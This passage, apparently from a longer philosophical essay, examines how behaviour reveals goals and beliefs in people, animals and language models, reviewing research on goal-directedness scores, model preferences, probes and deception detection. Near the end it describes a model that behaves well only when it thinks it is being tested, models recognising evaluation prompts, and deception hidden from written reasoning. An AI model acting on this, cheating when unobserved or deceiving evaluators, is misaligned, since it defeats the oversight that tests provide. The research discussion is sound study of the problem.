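Behaviour can be harder to interpret when it comes from a person's sense of who they are. Daniel finds a wallet on an empty street, walks 20 minutes to return it and refuses a reward. He thinks of himself as honest, and an honest person returns a wallet. If he had only wanted the owner to have it back, he would have been just as happy to let a passing policeman take it, and he wasn't. If he wants to be honest, and not just to look honest, we can expect him to return money even when nobody could ever find out.

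A person's self-image can lead them to avoid the activity it concerns. *Urges vs. Goals*, a post on LessWrong, mentions people who believe they are good at chess and avoid any opponent strong enough to prove them wrong. An observer who sees one of them turn down a tournament will probably infer that the player doesn't care much about chess. The same post suggests that someone may install the free operating system Linux because it seems like what a supporter of free software would do, with no consequence in mind. If we say he wants to be a supporter of free software, it is unclear what he has left to achieve, since he already is one. He would have to want his conduct to keep meeting a standard, and that standard may be vague until he faces a choice.

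### Does every act have a desire behind it?

Defenders of the belief-desire model have a general reply to such cases. Petersson says that moods, feelings, intentions and similar states either reduce to beliefs and desires or are "contingent explanatory factors" on another level. Priya's mood, like a drug or a bad night's sleep, could change how much she wants things without being one of her reasons for staying in. Meera's curiosity and Daniel's sense of himself could be desires with very general content. This is a fair way to treat all three, and we don't need to add a third basic kind of state alongside belief and desire to explain them.

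The belief-desire model can explain actions too easily. In a chapter called *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, the philosopher Adrian Piper describes a self-fulfilling hypothesis that a person must have had some desire in order to act. If acting proves by definition that a person wanted the result, someone who searches his motives and finds no such desire can still be wrong to conclude that he had none. The desire is then a theoretical construct. Piper suspects that people find desires everywhere partly because their economics and politics describe everyone as pursuing personal satisfaction. Among the Tabwa, an African people, a field researcher who asked what somebody wanted was typically told in detail what normally happens in the circumstances.

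People can have desires without a word for them, just as they can have high blood pressure without a word for it, so the Tabwa's lack of such a word is weak evidence against the model. Petersson does not think introspection settles the matter either, because people have private access to some of their inner life but not to the states that produce their behaviour. He judges claims about what someone wants by whether they help us predict what that person will do. If gossips say that a man married for money, we believe them more readily when he divorces his wife on learning that she is broke. "Tom wanted to do whatever he did" is worthless by this test, because nothing Tom did could count against it.

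*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a post on LessWrong, applies a similar test to animals. Experimenters can predict a rat's behaviour better by treating it as directed towards food than by treating it as a fixed routine. Some of an infected ant's actions help it survive and others harm it, so treating it as pursuing one coherent aim all day would make its behaviour harder to predict. Tom's Sunday resembles the ant's day, because an observer can predict his behaviour better by expecting him to keep switching than by looking for one thing he wants.

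### Habits

Habits raise a different problem, because a habit can look like the pursuit of a definite goal. A man who sets off for the supermarket on Saturday may take the road to his office out of habit, though he doesn't want to go there. Someone watching the car would see it following an efficient route to the office and infer that he had work to do.

Psychologists distinguish goal-directed action, which depends on wanting an outcome and believing that the action leads to it, from habit, in which a familiar situation triggers an action that has brought rewards in the past. They use an outcome-devaluation test to tell the two apart:

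1. Train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, make the pellets unattractive, by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by making it feel sick after eating them.
3. Return the rat to the lever, but deliver no pellets, so that it can't learn anything new about what pressing brings.

A rat that presses a lever because it wants pellets should press less as soon as it stops wanting them, and rats with moderate training do. After long training, rats often press almost as much as before, even though they don't eat the pellets they are offered. Researchers have found it harder to produce the same change in people by training alone.

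A simple calculation shows why watching the rat beforehand is no help. Suppose each press delivers a pellet worth 1, and the two possible causes of pressing are

goal-directed value = chance of a pellet × present value of a pellet

new habit strength = h + 0.1 × (reward − h)

where h is the old habit strength, which starts at 0. After 50 presses, the goal-directed value is 1 and the habit strength is 0.99, so either could explain the rat's enthusiasm. When the pellets lose their appeal, the goal-directed value falls to 0 at once. The habit strength stays at 0.99 until presses start to go unrewarded, and is still 0.35 after ten of those.

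An inverse reinforcement learning program given only data from the training would assign the pellets a high reward and wrongly predict that the rat will stop pressing after devaluation. Given data from the final step too, it might infer that the rat enjoys pressing levers. This explanation can be tested, because it predicts that the rat will go out of its way to reach a lever, whereas we wouldn't expect that from a habit triggered by the sight of this particular lever.

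Defenders of the model could say that habits aren't intentional actions, as Sinhababu says of the wall-kicking. But he also discusses the philosopher Sarah Paul's case of people who drive home on autopilot, and we would normally say they drove home intentionally. A better answer is that the journey as a whole serves a desire to be at home, while habit produces many of the individual turns. An observer can infer that desire from the whole route, but shouldn't infer much from the driver's choice of lane.

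### Acting against what one believes

Visitors to a glass walkway at the Grand Canyon, 4,000 feet above the canyon floor, believe that it is safe, or they wouldn't step onto it. Some of them still cling to the side. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, explains this with a state she calls "alief", which is made up of a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. The visitor sees the drop, feels afraid and prepares to retreat. An alief produces this response directly, whereas a belief has to combine with a desire to produce action.

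An observer who assumes that the visitor is acting on her beliefs will conclude that she thinks the glass may break. Gendler replies that the visitor would bet that it will hold. She isn't allowing for a small risk either, just as a cinema-goer who shrieks at a slime monster doesn't leave thinking it was lucky that the slime stayed on the screen. People can also act this way without having forgotten the facts. Gendler once borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home, then searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash in, even though she was thinking about the missing wallet as she searched.

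Other philosophers doubt that these cases need a new kind of state. Eric Mandelbaum's *Against Alief* argues that if aliefs can be true or false, they look like beliefs, which also come with feelings and readiness to act. Somebody who believes there is a tiger in her bed is frightened and ready to run. If aliefs are only associations, the paper argues, they can't explain enough. In one experiment, people watched an experimenter fill two bottles with sugar, and labelled one "sodium cyanide" themselves. They were reluctant to drink from the glass containing sugar from that bottle. A mere association between cyanide, danger and avoidance doesn't specify which glass to avoid.

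Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. For example, a visitor may be certain that the glass will hold but still cling to the side because she hates vertigo. The wallet is harder to explain, since Gendler had nothing to gain from searching. Habit might explain it, though, if holding cash triggered her usual routine for putting it away. The cases may have several explanations, so an observer needs to be careful before inferring a false belief from any of them.

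### Intentions that settle a question

Suppose Nadia takes the hospital job and doesn't reconsider when the clinic then offers her £200 a year more than the hospital. An observer may conclude that she would give up at least £200 a year to work at the hospital, but perhaps she had no preference and regards the matter as closed.

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that intentions close questions in this way, and that a belief and a desire together can't. In his example, someone wants to go to Tanner library at noon more than he wants anything else, but he may still be wondering whether to go to a concert instead. If he intends to go to the library, he stops deliberating about it unless he learns something relevant, and works out which bus to take. The intention also controls what he does when noon comes.

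Sinhababu argues that a suitably placed desire and belief can do all of this. On his account, someone intends an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. He wants the outcome.
2. He believes that a certain situation will come up, and that acting in a certain way then would make the outcome more likely.
3. If he believed that the situation had arrived, this desire and belief would make him start to act, without further reasoning about what to do.

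The second condition allows people to intend things they don't expect to achieve. A basketball player who shoots from beyond the halfway line in the last second intends to score, although he knows he will probably miss.

The account explains Bratman's observations through the ordinary effects of beliefs and desires. A desire to be at the library draws attention to ways of getting there, including buses. People rarely reconsider any attitude without a prompt, so their tendency to leave intentions alone needs no special explanation. Someone who believes he will be at the library at noon can't seriously plan to be at a concert then. Sinhababu points out that this last effect doesn't require a present desire. In his example, Mike expects a strange new intention to take him to the library at noon, so he will avoid making other plans for that time even if he doesn't currently want to go.

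Another defender, Michael Ridge, adds a desire not to deliberate any further. Sinhababu rejects this because a desire directs attention to its object. People who had made up their minds would therefore keep checking whether they had started to deliberate again, but they usually stop thinking about the question.

Sinhababu's account also explains why some intentions don't last. A hungry man who intends to eat three pies in a contest may change his mind after one, even though he has learned nothing new, because eating it has weakened his desire. In another of his examples, Tanya changes her mind between vodka and tequila several times on her way to the bar, because small shifts in her desires alter which one she wants more.

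The two theories differ over someone who has decided between options she wants almost equally. On Bratman's view, Nadia should tend to stick with the hospital job even if her liking for the clinic job grows slightly. If only her present desires mattered, she should waver as Tanya does. Sinhababu can appeal to her firm belief that she will work at the hospital, but he also allows such beliefs to change when the desires do. One can therefore ask why small fluctuations unsettle some close decisions and not others, though he could answer that changing jobs is more trouble than changing drinks. On both views, an observer should treat what Nadia turns down after deciding as weaker evidence of her preferences than what she turned down before.

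### Choosing independently of desire

Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, departs further from the model. He thinks people have a power to choose "independently of the desires" to which they are subject. Someone with this power could choose against her strongest desire. Wallace doesn't argue directly for the power in this paper, but uses it to explain how people can skilfully pursue ends they think are bad.

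One of Wallace's examples is a person who thinks she shouldn't buy a bottle of rum but decides to do so anyway. She keeps looking even after finding the first shop closed and the second out of rum. Wallace argues that a person can carry out a plan efficiently without endorsing it, so an observer would be wrong to infer from her persistence that she thinks the rum is worth the trouble. He also describes "volitional inertia", as when somebody goes on flipping through television channels long after realising there is nothing to watch. Here too, an observer would be wrong to infer that the person values what they are doing.

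Defenders of the belief-desire model can accept these descriptions and say that she wants the rum more than she wants to follow her own advice. Part of the disagreement is about words. Wallace uses "desire" to mean an attraction to a course of action that the person can notice and reflect on. If a desire is instead any state that disposes a person to bring something about, then a decision to resist every attraction she feels may express another desire. The rest of the disagreement is about whether the relative strength of her desires and beliefs determined her choice, or whether the choice added something of its own. This is hard to settle from her behaviour, since an observer can always say afterwards that the desire she acted on was the strongest.

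One of Wallace's own remarks seems to favour the simpler view. He imagines burning a roommate's books out of spite, and thinks he would almost certainly stop if a football game on television caught his interest, because his anger would have faded. If choice were largely independent of desire, it would be surprising that he needs the anger to keep going. Wallace can reply that the anger makes the option tempting without determining whether he takes it.

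### Goals as pictures

Even an agent with a definite goal may not have a utility for every possible outcome. Richard Ngo, in the post *On Goal-Models* (2026), proposes thinking of goals as "goal-models", which resemble world models but represent how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo takes the idea from predictive processing, a theory that treats both beliefs and goals as models that generate predictions, with beliefs mainly predicting observations and goals mainly predicting actions.

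A utility function covers every possible world but usually scores each one by fairly simple features, such as how much of each good a household consumes. A goal-model is far more detailed but useful only near its target. For example, an architect designing a cathedral may know exactly how the windows should fit the vault but have no idea whether she would prefer a 40% chance of one flawed cathedral to a 60% chance of another. Ngo thinks this is the wrong question to ask her, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that an agent can answer every question of that kind.

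An agent with a goal-model can steer when it is near the target. Ngo borrows the distinction between selection and control from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process evaluates many options and outputs the best, as when a program tries thousands of settings for a neural network and keeps one. A control process follows a single path and corrects its course as it goes, like a heat-seeking missile. Many systems do both. A chess program plays one game, in which every move affects the outcome, but it chooses each move by searching through many possibilities.

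A thermostat shows how steering can mislead an observer. Suppose that it sets the heating to

heating = 2 × (20 − temperature)

so a room at 17 degrees gets 6 units of heat and a room at 19 degrees gets 2. An observer could describe it as maximising −(T − 20)², where T is the temperature, or equally well as minimising the plain distance from 20. These utilities disagree about gambles. Given a choice between a certain 18 degrees and an even chance of 16 or 20, the squared version prefers the certain 18 (−4 against −8), while the plain version is indifferent (−2 against −2). The thermostat has no attitude to gambles at all. An observer who fits a utility function to it will find one anyway, and which one he finds will depend on the formula he started with.

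Steering is less useful when the target is far away. In Ngo's example, a school student who wants to run a major company first has to select a plan, and she needs a standard for selecting it. Ngo suggests that this standard comes from another control process, in which people adjust their lives to fit an idea of themselves, such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful". They may also avoid evidence that the idea is false. This describes Daniel and the cautious chess player fairly well, but it fits Tom less well, because he has no picture of how his Sunday should go. Priya may still have a clear picture of a good week, and her mood may only have weakened her efforts to reach it, as if the 2 in the thermostat's formula had become 0.5.

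One reader of the post argued that the student's choice of plan is still control in Demski's sense, because she will have only one career. A clearer case of selection would be a dancer who learns six dances, performs them all for her coach and lets the coach pick. Another reader asked where identities come from and why some are preferable to others. The reply was that people prefer identities that fit their earlier ones, and that the process starts from whatever the brain chemically rewarded in the past. That brings reward back into the explanation, although people can hold on to an identity even under torture.

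Another commenter described a simple program that already works somewhat like this. It learns to predict how games unfold, then takes the action it predicts for a player who goes on to win. It needs no utility function and plays decently, but it doesn't model cause and effect and doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to win. If winning players in its data often slow down once they are safely ahead, it might slow down at the start. An observer who assumed the program was choosing the best means to victory would conclude that it believed slowing down helps.

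Ngo calls the proposal inchoate and admits to not knowing exactly what a world model is. One sympathetic reader compared a goal-model to a program's source code and a utility function to a table listing its outputs. On this comparison, an observer can sometimes work out a ranking of outcomes from a goal-model, at least for familiar situations. But a ranking doesn't show how the architect would revise her plans if something central to them, such as the saint to whom she dedicated the cathedral, turned out not to exist.

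## What does behaviour show about the goals of language models?

Suppose a language model answers every question with the word "banana". Its behaviour maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the answer "banana" and 0 to every other answer. We can construct a utility function like this for any behaviour, so we can't predict what a language model will do just from knowing that it maximises some utility function. We can call this the triviality objection.

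The claim that an agent maximises a utility function becomes informative if the observer limits which utility functions count. The observer could rule out very complicated ones, or require utility to depend on the results of actions and not on the actions themselves. A mouse that moves toward cheese, whether it is on the left or the right, maximises a utility function that depends only on whether it gets cheese. A mouse that always moves left maximises such a function only if it is indifferent to cheese.

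### Goals that predict behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the second restriction into a score. They start from Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. Their method assigns utilities to results, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and predicts the mouse's moves with the softmax rule, using whichever β predicts them best. The score is the improvement over random guessing:

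score = average of log P(action) − log(1 / number of actions)

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing with equal probabilities would give log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best-fitting β | Score |
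|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.69 |
| 0% | Minus infinity | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, since both are equally unlikely to be moving at random. The score therefore can't show whether the first mouse dislikes cheese or always picks the worst way of getting it.

An agent gets a lower score when its goal is easier to achieve. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues widened an agent's target from one square of a grid to as many as four. The score of a perfect agent fell because more of the possible policies would have done well. The score also can't distinguish final desires from instrumental ones. If the mouse can affect whether it gets cheese only through the square it ends up on, its score for wanting to be on certain squares is at least as high as its score for wanting cheese.

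If utility can depend on the actions themselves, any agent that follows a fixed rule gets the highest possible score, which is the triviality objection again. MacDermott and colleagues accept that scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore reveal little. This is a serious limit for a chatbot, which only writes text. An agent that edits files or books flights is easier to assess, because an observer can specify the results in advance and check whether the agent brings them about.

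In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no score of this kind can be objective. In one example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that has none. No route is better than any other, so a determined search looks the same as aimless wandering. The method gives every mouse in this maze a score of 0, which is also the highest score possible there. This doesn't seem a serious problem, since no one could tell whether a mouse likes cheese by watching it in a maze without any.

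Their objection about detail is stronger. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same moves. An observer could rule out some of these by replacing the cheese with bread, but there would always be finer distinctions left to test. Other agents add to the difficulty. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, its best move depends on whether the other mouse has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing. Calculating what each should do, given what it thinks the other thinks, quickly becomes impractical.

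Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well the observer's model fits the system, rather than a property of the system alone. That seems right, but the score isn't arbitrary, because two observers who choose the same utilities and environment should get the same number.

### Ability or effort?

A mouse with a blocked nose may want cheese very much and still score close to 0. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove the effect of ability by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

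goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

They tested eight models on tasks with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the simplest task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers first measured how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully while building.

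Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model's accuracy should allow it to average 17 cm, but its towers average only 16.5 cm. It has gained 1.5 cm over chance out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A less accurate model could build shorter towers and still score 1 if it did as well as its accuracy allowed.

Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that how fully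 a model uses its abilities depends on the model as well as the task. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. The method measures only how hard a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish promptly, either of which would lead to fewer measurements. A low score can therefore result from one of these other goals rather than from weak pursuit of the instructed one. It could also result from poor planning if a model doesn't realise how much the measurements matter, although the researchers' reading of the transcripts suggests that the models nearly always had the right approach.

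### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had put in the instructions. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders, because a model may tend to pick the first option.

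To turn the answers into utilities, they treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1) = 0.84. This resembles the formula for fitting reward models to human raters' choices, except that each outcome has its own amount of randomness.

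The researchers then tested how far the answers resembled those of an expected-utility maximiser.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the model ever prefer A to B, B to C and C to A? | In under 1% of sampled triples for the largest models |
| Is a gamble worth the average of its outcomes? | More nearly so in more capable models |
| Does the model value a situation according to where it is likely to lead? | More nearly so in more capable models |
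| Does the model pick its highest-utility option when it answers freely? | More than 60% of the time for the largest models |

Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, so the first result is striking. But a program that always chose the longer description would also never produce a cycle, and we wouldn't say it wanted anything. The results on gambles and on where situations lead are better evidence, because a program that followed a rule about wording would be unlikely to pass those tests. The last test used questions such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The model's ranking carried over to this different kind of question, but the model still only had to name a painting.

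The most widely quoted results concern the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of N units of a good is a × log N + b, where a and b depend on the good, and looked for quantities of two goods with equal utility. If a is 1 for both goods and b is 2.3 higher for the first, one unit of the first has the same utility as e^2.3, or about 10, units of the second. By this method, one life in Japan had the same utility for GPT-4o as about ten lives in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model might deny having any such preference if asked directly.

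It is hard to tell which of these answers reveals what the model values. The question described the options as observations about the world, so, as in the umbrella problem, a model's answer could also depend on what it inferred from them. For example, a model that values all lives equally could still prefer news of one group of survivors if news of the other suggested a bigger disaster.

The answers also depend on which replies the researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 language models two further options, "equal preference" and "depends". When asked to state their preferences, the models chose one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The two-option method can represent indifference without the extra options. If a model has no preference and always answers "A", asking in both orders will give an even split, and the two outcomes will get equal utilities. But "depends" doesn't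 mean indifference, and equal utilities misdescribe a model whose preferences are incomplete, as Nadia's were between her two job offers.

Surveys of language models' cultural values have similar problems. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether such surveys measure something stable about a model, and whether its answers on a few issues predict its answers on others. They found significant limitations and called for researchers to check systematically how much a survey's design affects its results.

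*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) later replicated the finding that a single ranking predicts most forced choices. It fitted utilities to seven recent models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies, then predicted choices it had held back. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. The study then used the rankings in experiments on what the models do, and reports "A Utility-Behavior Gap" in its subtitle. A ranking that predicts what a model says it prefers, but not what the model works towards, would be closer to an opinion than to a desire.

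In a game, a model acts instead of only stating a preference, but its choices also depend on its beliefs about the other player. Suppose a model loses 2 points by sharing, and its partner may give back 3 in the next round. A selfish model that puts the chance of this at 80% expects to gain 0.8 × 3 − 2 = 0.4, so it shares. A generous model may share even if it expects nothing back. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore separates the utility of outcomes from the value of actions, which also depends on how the partner will respond and how many rounds remain. An observer could try to distinguish the two models in the last round, when a selfish model has no reason to share, but this works only if the model has noticed that the round is the last.

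### The useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's behaviour with evidence from inside it. Their paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, was presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They gave the model a grid written as text, and it moved one square at a time towards a goal square. It made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as going right.

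The researchers then added a key and a locked door blocking the way to the goal. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, which now had no use, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It reached the goal 98.9% of the time, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the non-optimal ones went towards the key. In an open grid, perhaps half of the wrong moves would go towards the key by chance, so 75% is suggestive but not overwhelming.

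In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key 67.3% of the time, although that route had no advantage. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without the key (71.4% against 75.5%).

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, since keys usually matter in games, and that its instructions didn't always override this association. The model might instead have had a goal of collecting keys, or have mistakenly believed that it needed this one. Further tests could help distinguish between these explanations.

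| Explanation | If the instructions say there is no door | If the key is a long detour away |
|---|---|---|
| A goal of collecting keys | Still goes for the key | Still goes for the key |
| A learned association | Probably still goes for the key | Mostly ignores the key |
| A mistaken belief that it needs the key | Ignores the key | Still goes for the key |

The learned association seems the most likely of the three explanations. A model that had a strong goal of collecting keys, or that usually believed it needed one, would have taken a nearby key in more than 17% of runs. A weak goal is harder to rule out. If a desire is any state that disposes an agent to bring something about, even a slight tendency to collect keys might count. The devaluation test for habits in rats suggests a way to distinguish a desire from a habit. If the tendency disappeared when the model learned that the key was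 useless, it would look like a desire for what the key can do, but if it continued, it would look more like a habit.

The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to find out what it represented as it moved. Using the activations from just before the model began to reason, a probe correctly labelled about 70% of squares as wall, open, goal or the agent's own position. It placed the goal and the agent within two squares of their true positions on average. In a setting where this probe reached 76% accuracy, a simpler one limited to weighted sums of the activations reached only 39%.

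A decoded map estimates the model's beliefs, so an observer can check whether a wrong move was sensible given those beliefs. On average, 57.9% of moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures come from the model's imprecise map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but a badly decoded map would also make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, the decoded maps fitted the model's moves slightly less well than the real grids did (82.5% against about 87%).

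The activations also contained some information about plans. A probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. After reasoning, the activations contained less information about the map and distant moves, and more about the next move.

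These results show what information a probe can decode, but not that the model uses it to choose its moves. When the researchers altered activations to represent a different position for the goal or the agent, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They also ran the probes on grids without keys, so the decoded maps do not show why the model went for a key.

Probes can fail even when two systems have learned different tasks. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can achieve the same goal in too many different ways for the goal to be recognisable inside them. But using raw weights makes this an unusually hard test, and Arghal and colleagues' results suggest that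 activations recorded during a task may be easier to interpret.

### Why is a language model harder to interpret than a dog?

A dog owner who sees her dog run to an empty food bowl can infer that the dog thinks there is food in it, because she knows dogs like food. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that observers of animals can usually assume a few basic drives, such as feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. The observers can then hold the goal fixed and infer the belief, as economists did with tennis servers. With a language model, nobody is sure which drives to assume, if any, so both the goal and the belief are uncertain.

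The observer also has less independent evidence about a chatbot than about a person. If a man says he has no money and then buys a car, his action contradicts his words. A chatbot's statements are its only actions, so if it says one thing and later the opposite, there may be nothing else to show which it believes. Smith and colleagues think that agents that write code or use other software may be easier to interpret, because what they do can contradict what they say.

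Another difficulty is that language models readily play characters. In one test of honesty, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that everything was secure and described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. This counts as dishonest in the test. But an author who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying, so Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to make anyone believe something false.

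A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a language model from another company, they found it hard to make Gemini say otherwise, even after telling it to stop role-playing. The same request nearly always ended its role-play as a secret agent or similar character. They suggest that the Qwen prompt changed what Gemini believed about its identity, perhaps because the claim was plausible. If so, Gemini was honestly mistaken when it said it was Qwen, although an observer who had seen only its earlier answers would have called the statement a lie.

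A character's goals can be easy to infer even when they are little evidence about the model playing it. Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, had the language model Llama 3.1-8B play 36 characters in a simulated world. Each character combined one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good". A program given only the characters' behaviour and its results identified the motive 98–100% of the time. The best program identified the moral outlook only 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

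Starace and Soule explain the difference by noting that a character who wants wealth keeps choosing wealth, while several outlooks can lead to the same act. For example, one character may help a stranger out of kindness and another in the hope of a favour. The programs also did worse on characters played by other language models. In one case, a supposedly evil character reported a cruel prison warden to the authorities. The researchers think Llama's safety training probably explains behaviour like this, so an observer may be seeing a mixture of the character's goals and the model's own tendencies.

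A model may also behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. Suppose cheating on a task has a utility of 5 for a model when it isn't being tested and −10 when it is, and not cheating has a utility of 0. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to being tested, cheating has an expected utility of 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.5, so it behaves well. If that probability later falls to 0.1, the expected utility is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5, so it cheats. A model that dislikes cheating would behave just as well in the test. More tests of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two models, because the first one cheats only when it thinks it probably isn't being tested.

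There is some evidence that models can recognise tests. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether various prompts looked like ones they would meet in real use. The larger, newer models found most of the prompts from the honesty test much less plausible than real customers' prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to guess the job of the person who wrote each prompt, often answered that an AI safety researcher had written the honesty-test prompts. But the question itself may have drawn the model's attention to how artificial the prompts were, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not have noticed it while answering.

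If a model's written reasoning states a plan to mislead the user, an observer can usually be confident that the model intends to do so. But Smith and colleagues warn that such reasoning isn't always a faithful account of how a model reached its answer, and that future models may be able to deceive without writing anything down. An observer who relied only on written plans would then mistake those deceptions for honest answers.

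### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

Programmers already attribute beliefs to language models because it is useful. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a user sees a model give bad advice about a software project and concludes that the model thinks the project uses one tool when it uses another. The user corrects this in the prompt and expects better advice. Interpretationists such as Dennett hold that a model has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour in this way.

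Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents, which add memory and planning to a language model, have beliefs and desires. They argue that the leading accounts based on dispositions to act support this conclusion, as interpretationism does, because neither approach requires any particular inner structure. On some of these dispositional accounts, even a simple program trained by reinforcement learning could have beliefs if it responded to changes around it in ways that served its goal.

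Other accounts of belief and desire require conscious experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a belief includes dispositions to have certain experiences as well as dispositions to act and think. On this view, a language agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline believer. If desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, an agent without consciousness could have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could act from duty without pleasure. They also argue that if intelligent aliens visited us, we could know they had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious. The alien example is a persuasive argument against making consciousness part of the definition, though someone who holds the stricter view could say we would only be assuming that the aliens had beliefs and desires.

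A realist may object that the right behaviour isn't enough, whether or not the agent is conscious. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It could say everything a thoughtful person would say, but nothing inside it would resemble a belief. This is a good objection to relying on behaviour alone, but it is less worrying for language models because researchers can look inside them. The maps and plans that Arghal and colleagues decoded are at least candidates for the inner states a realist requires.

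The instability of a model's beliefs is a harder problem for both sides. A person who believes she is a nurse keeps that belief from one conversation to the next, and it affects much of what she does. Gemini may identify itself as Gemini in one conversation and as Qwen in another, depending on a sentence in the prompt. An interpretationist can still predict its behaviour within each conversation, but has to attribute a different set of beliefs to it each time. If the beliefs change with every prompt, attributing them to the underlying model adds little to a description of how it responds to prompts.

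One response is to attribute the beliefs and desires to the character. In the simulated town that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, every character ran on the same language model, but each had its own memory and goals. One character's desire to hold a Valentine's Day party explained what that character did for days, but it would not have helped predict what the others would do before they were invited. An interpretationist can therefore say that this character wanted a party without saying that the language model did.
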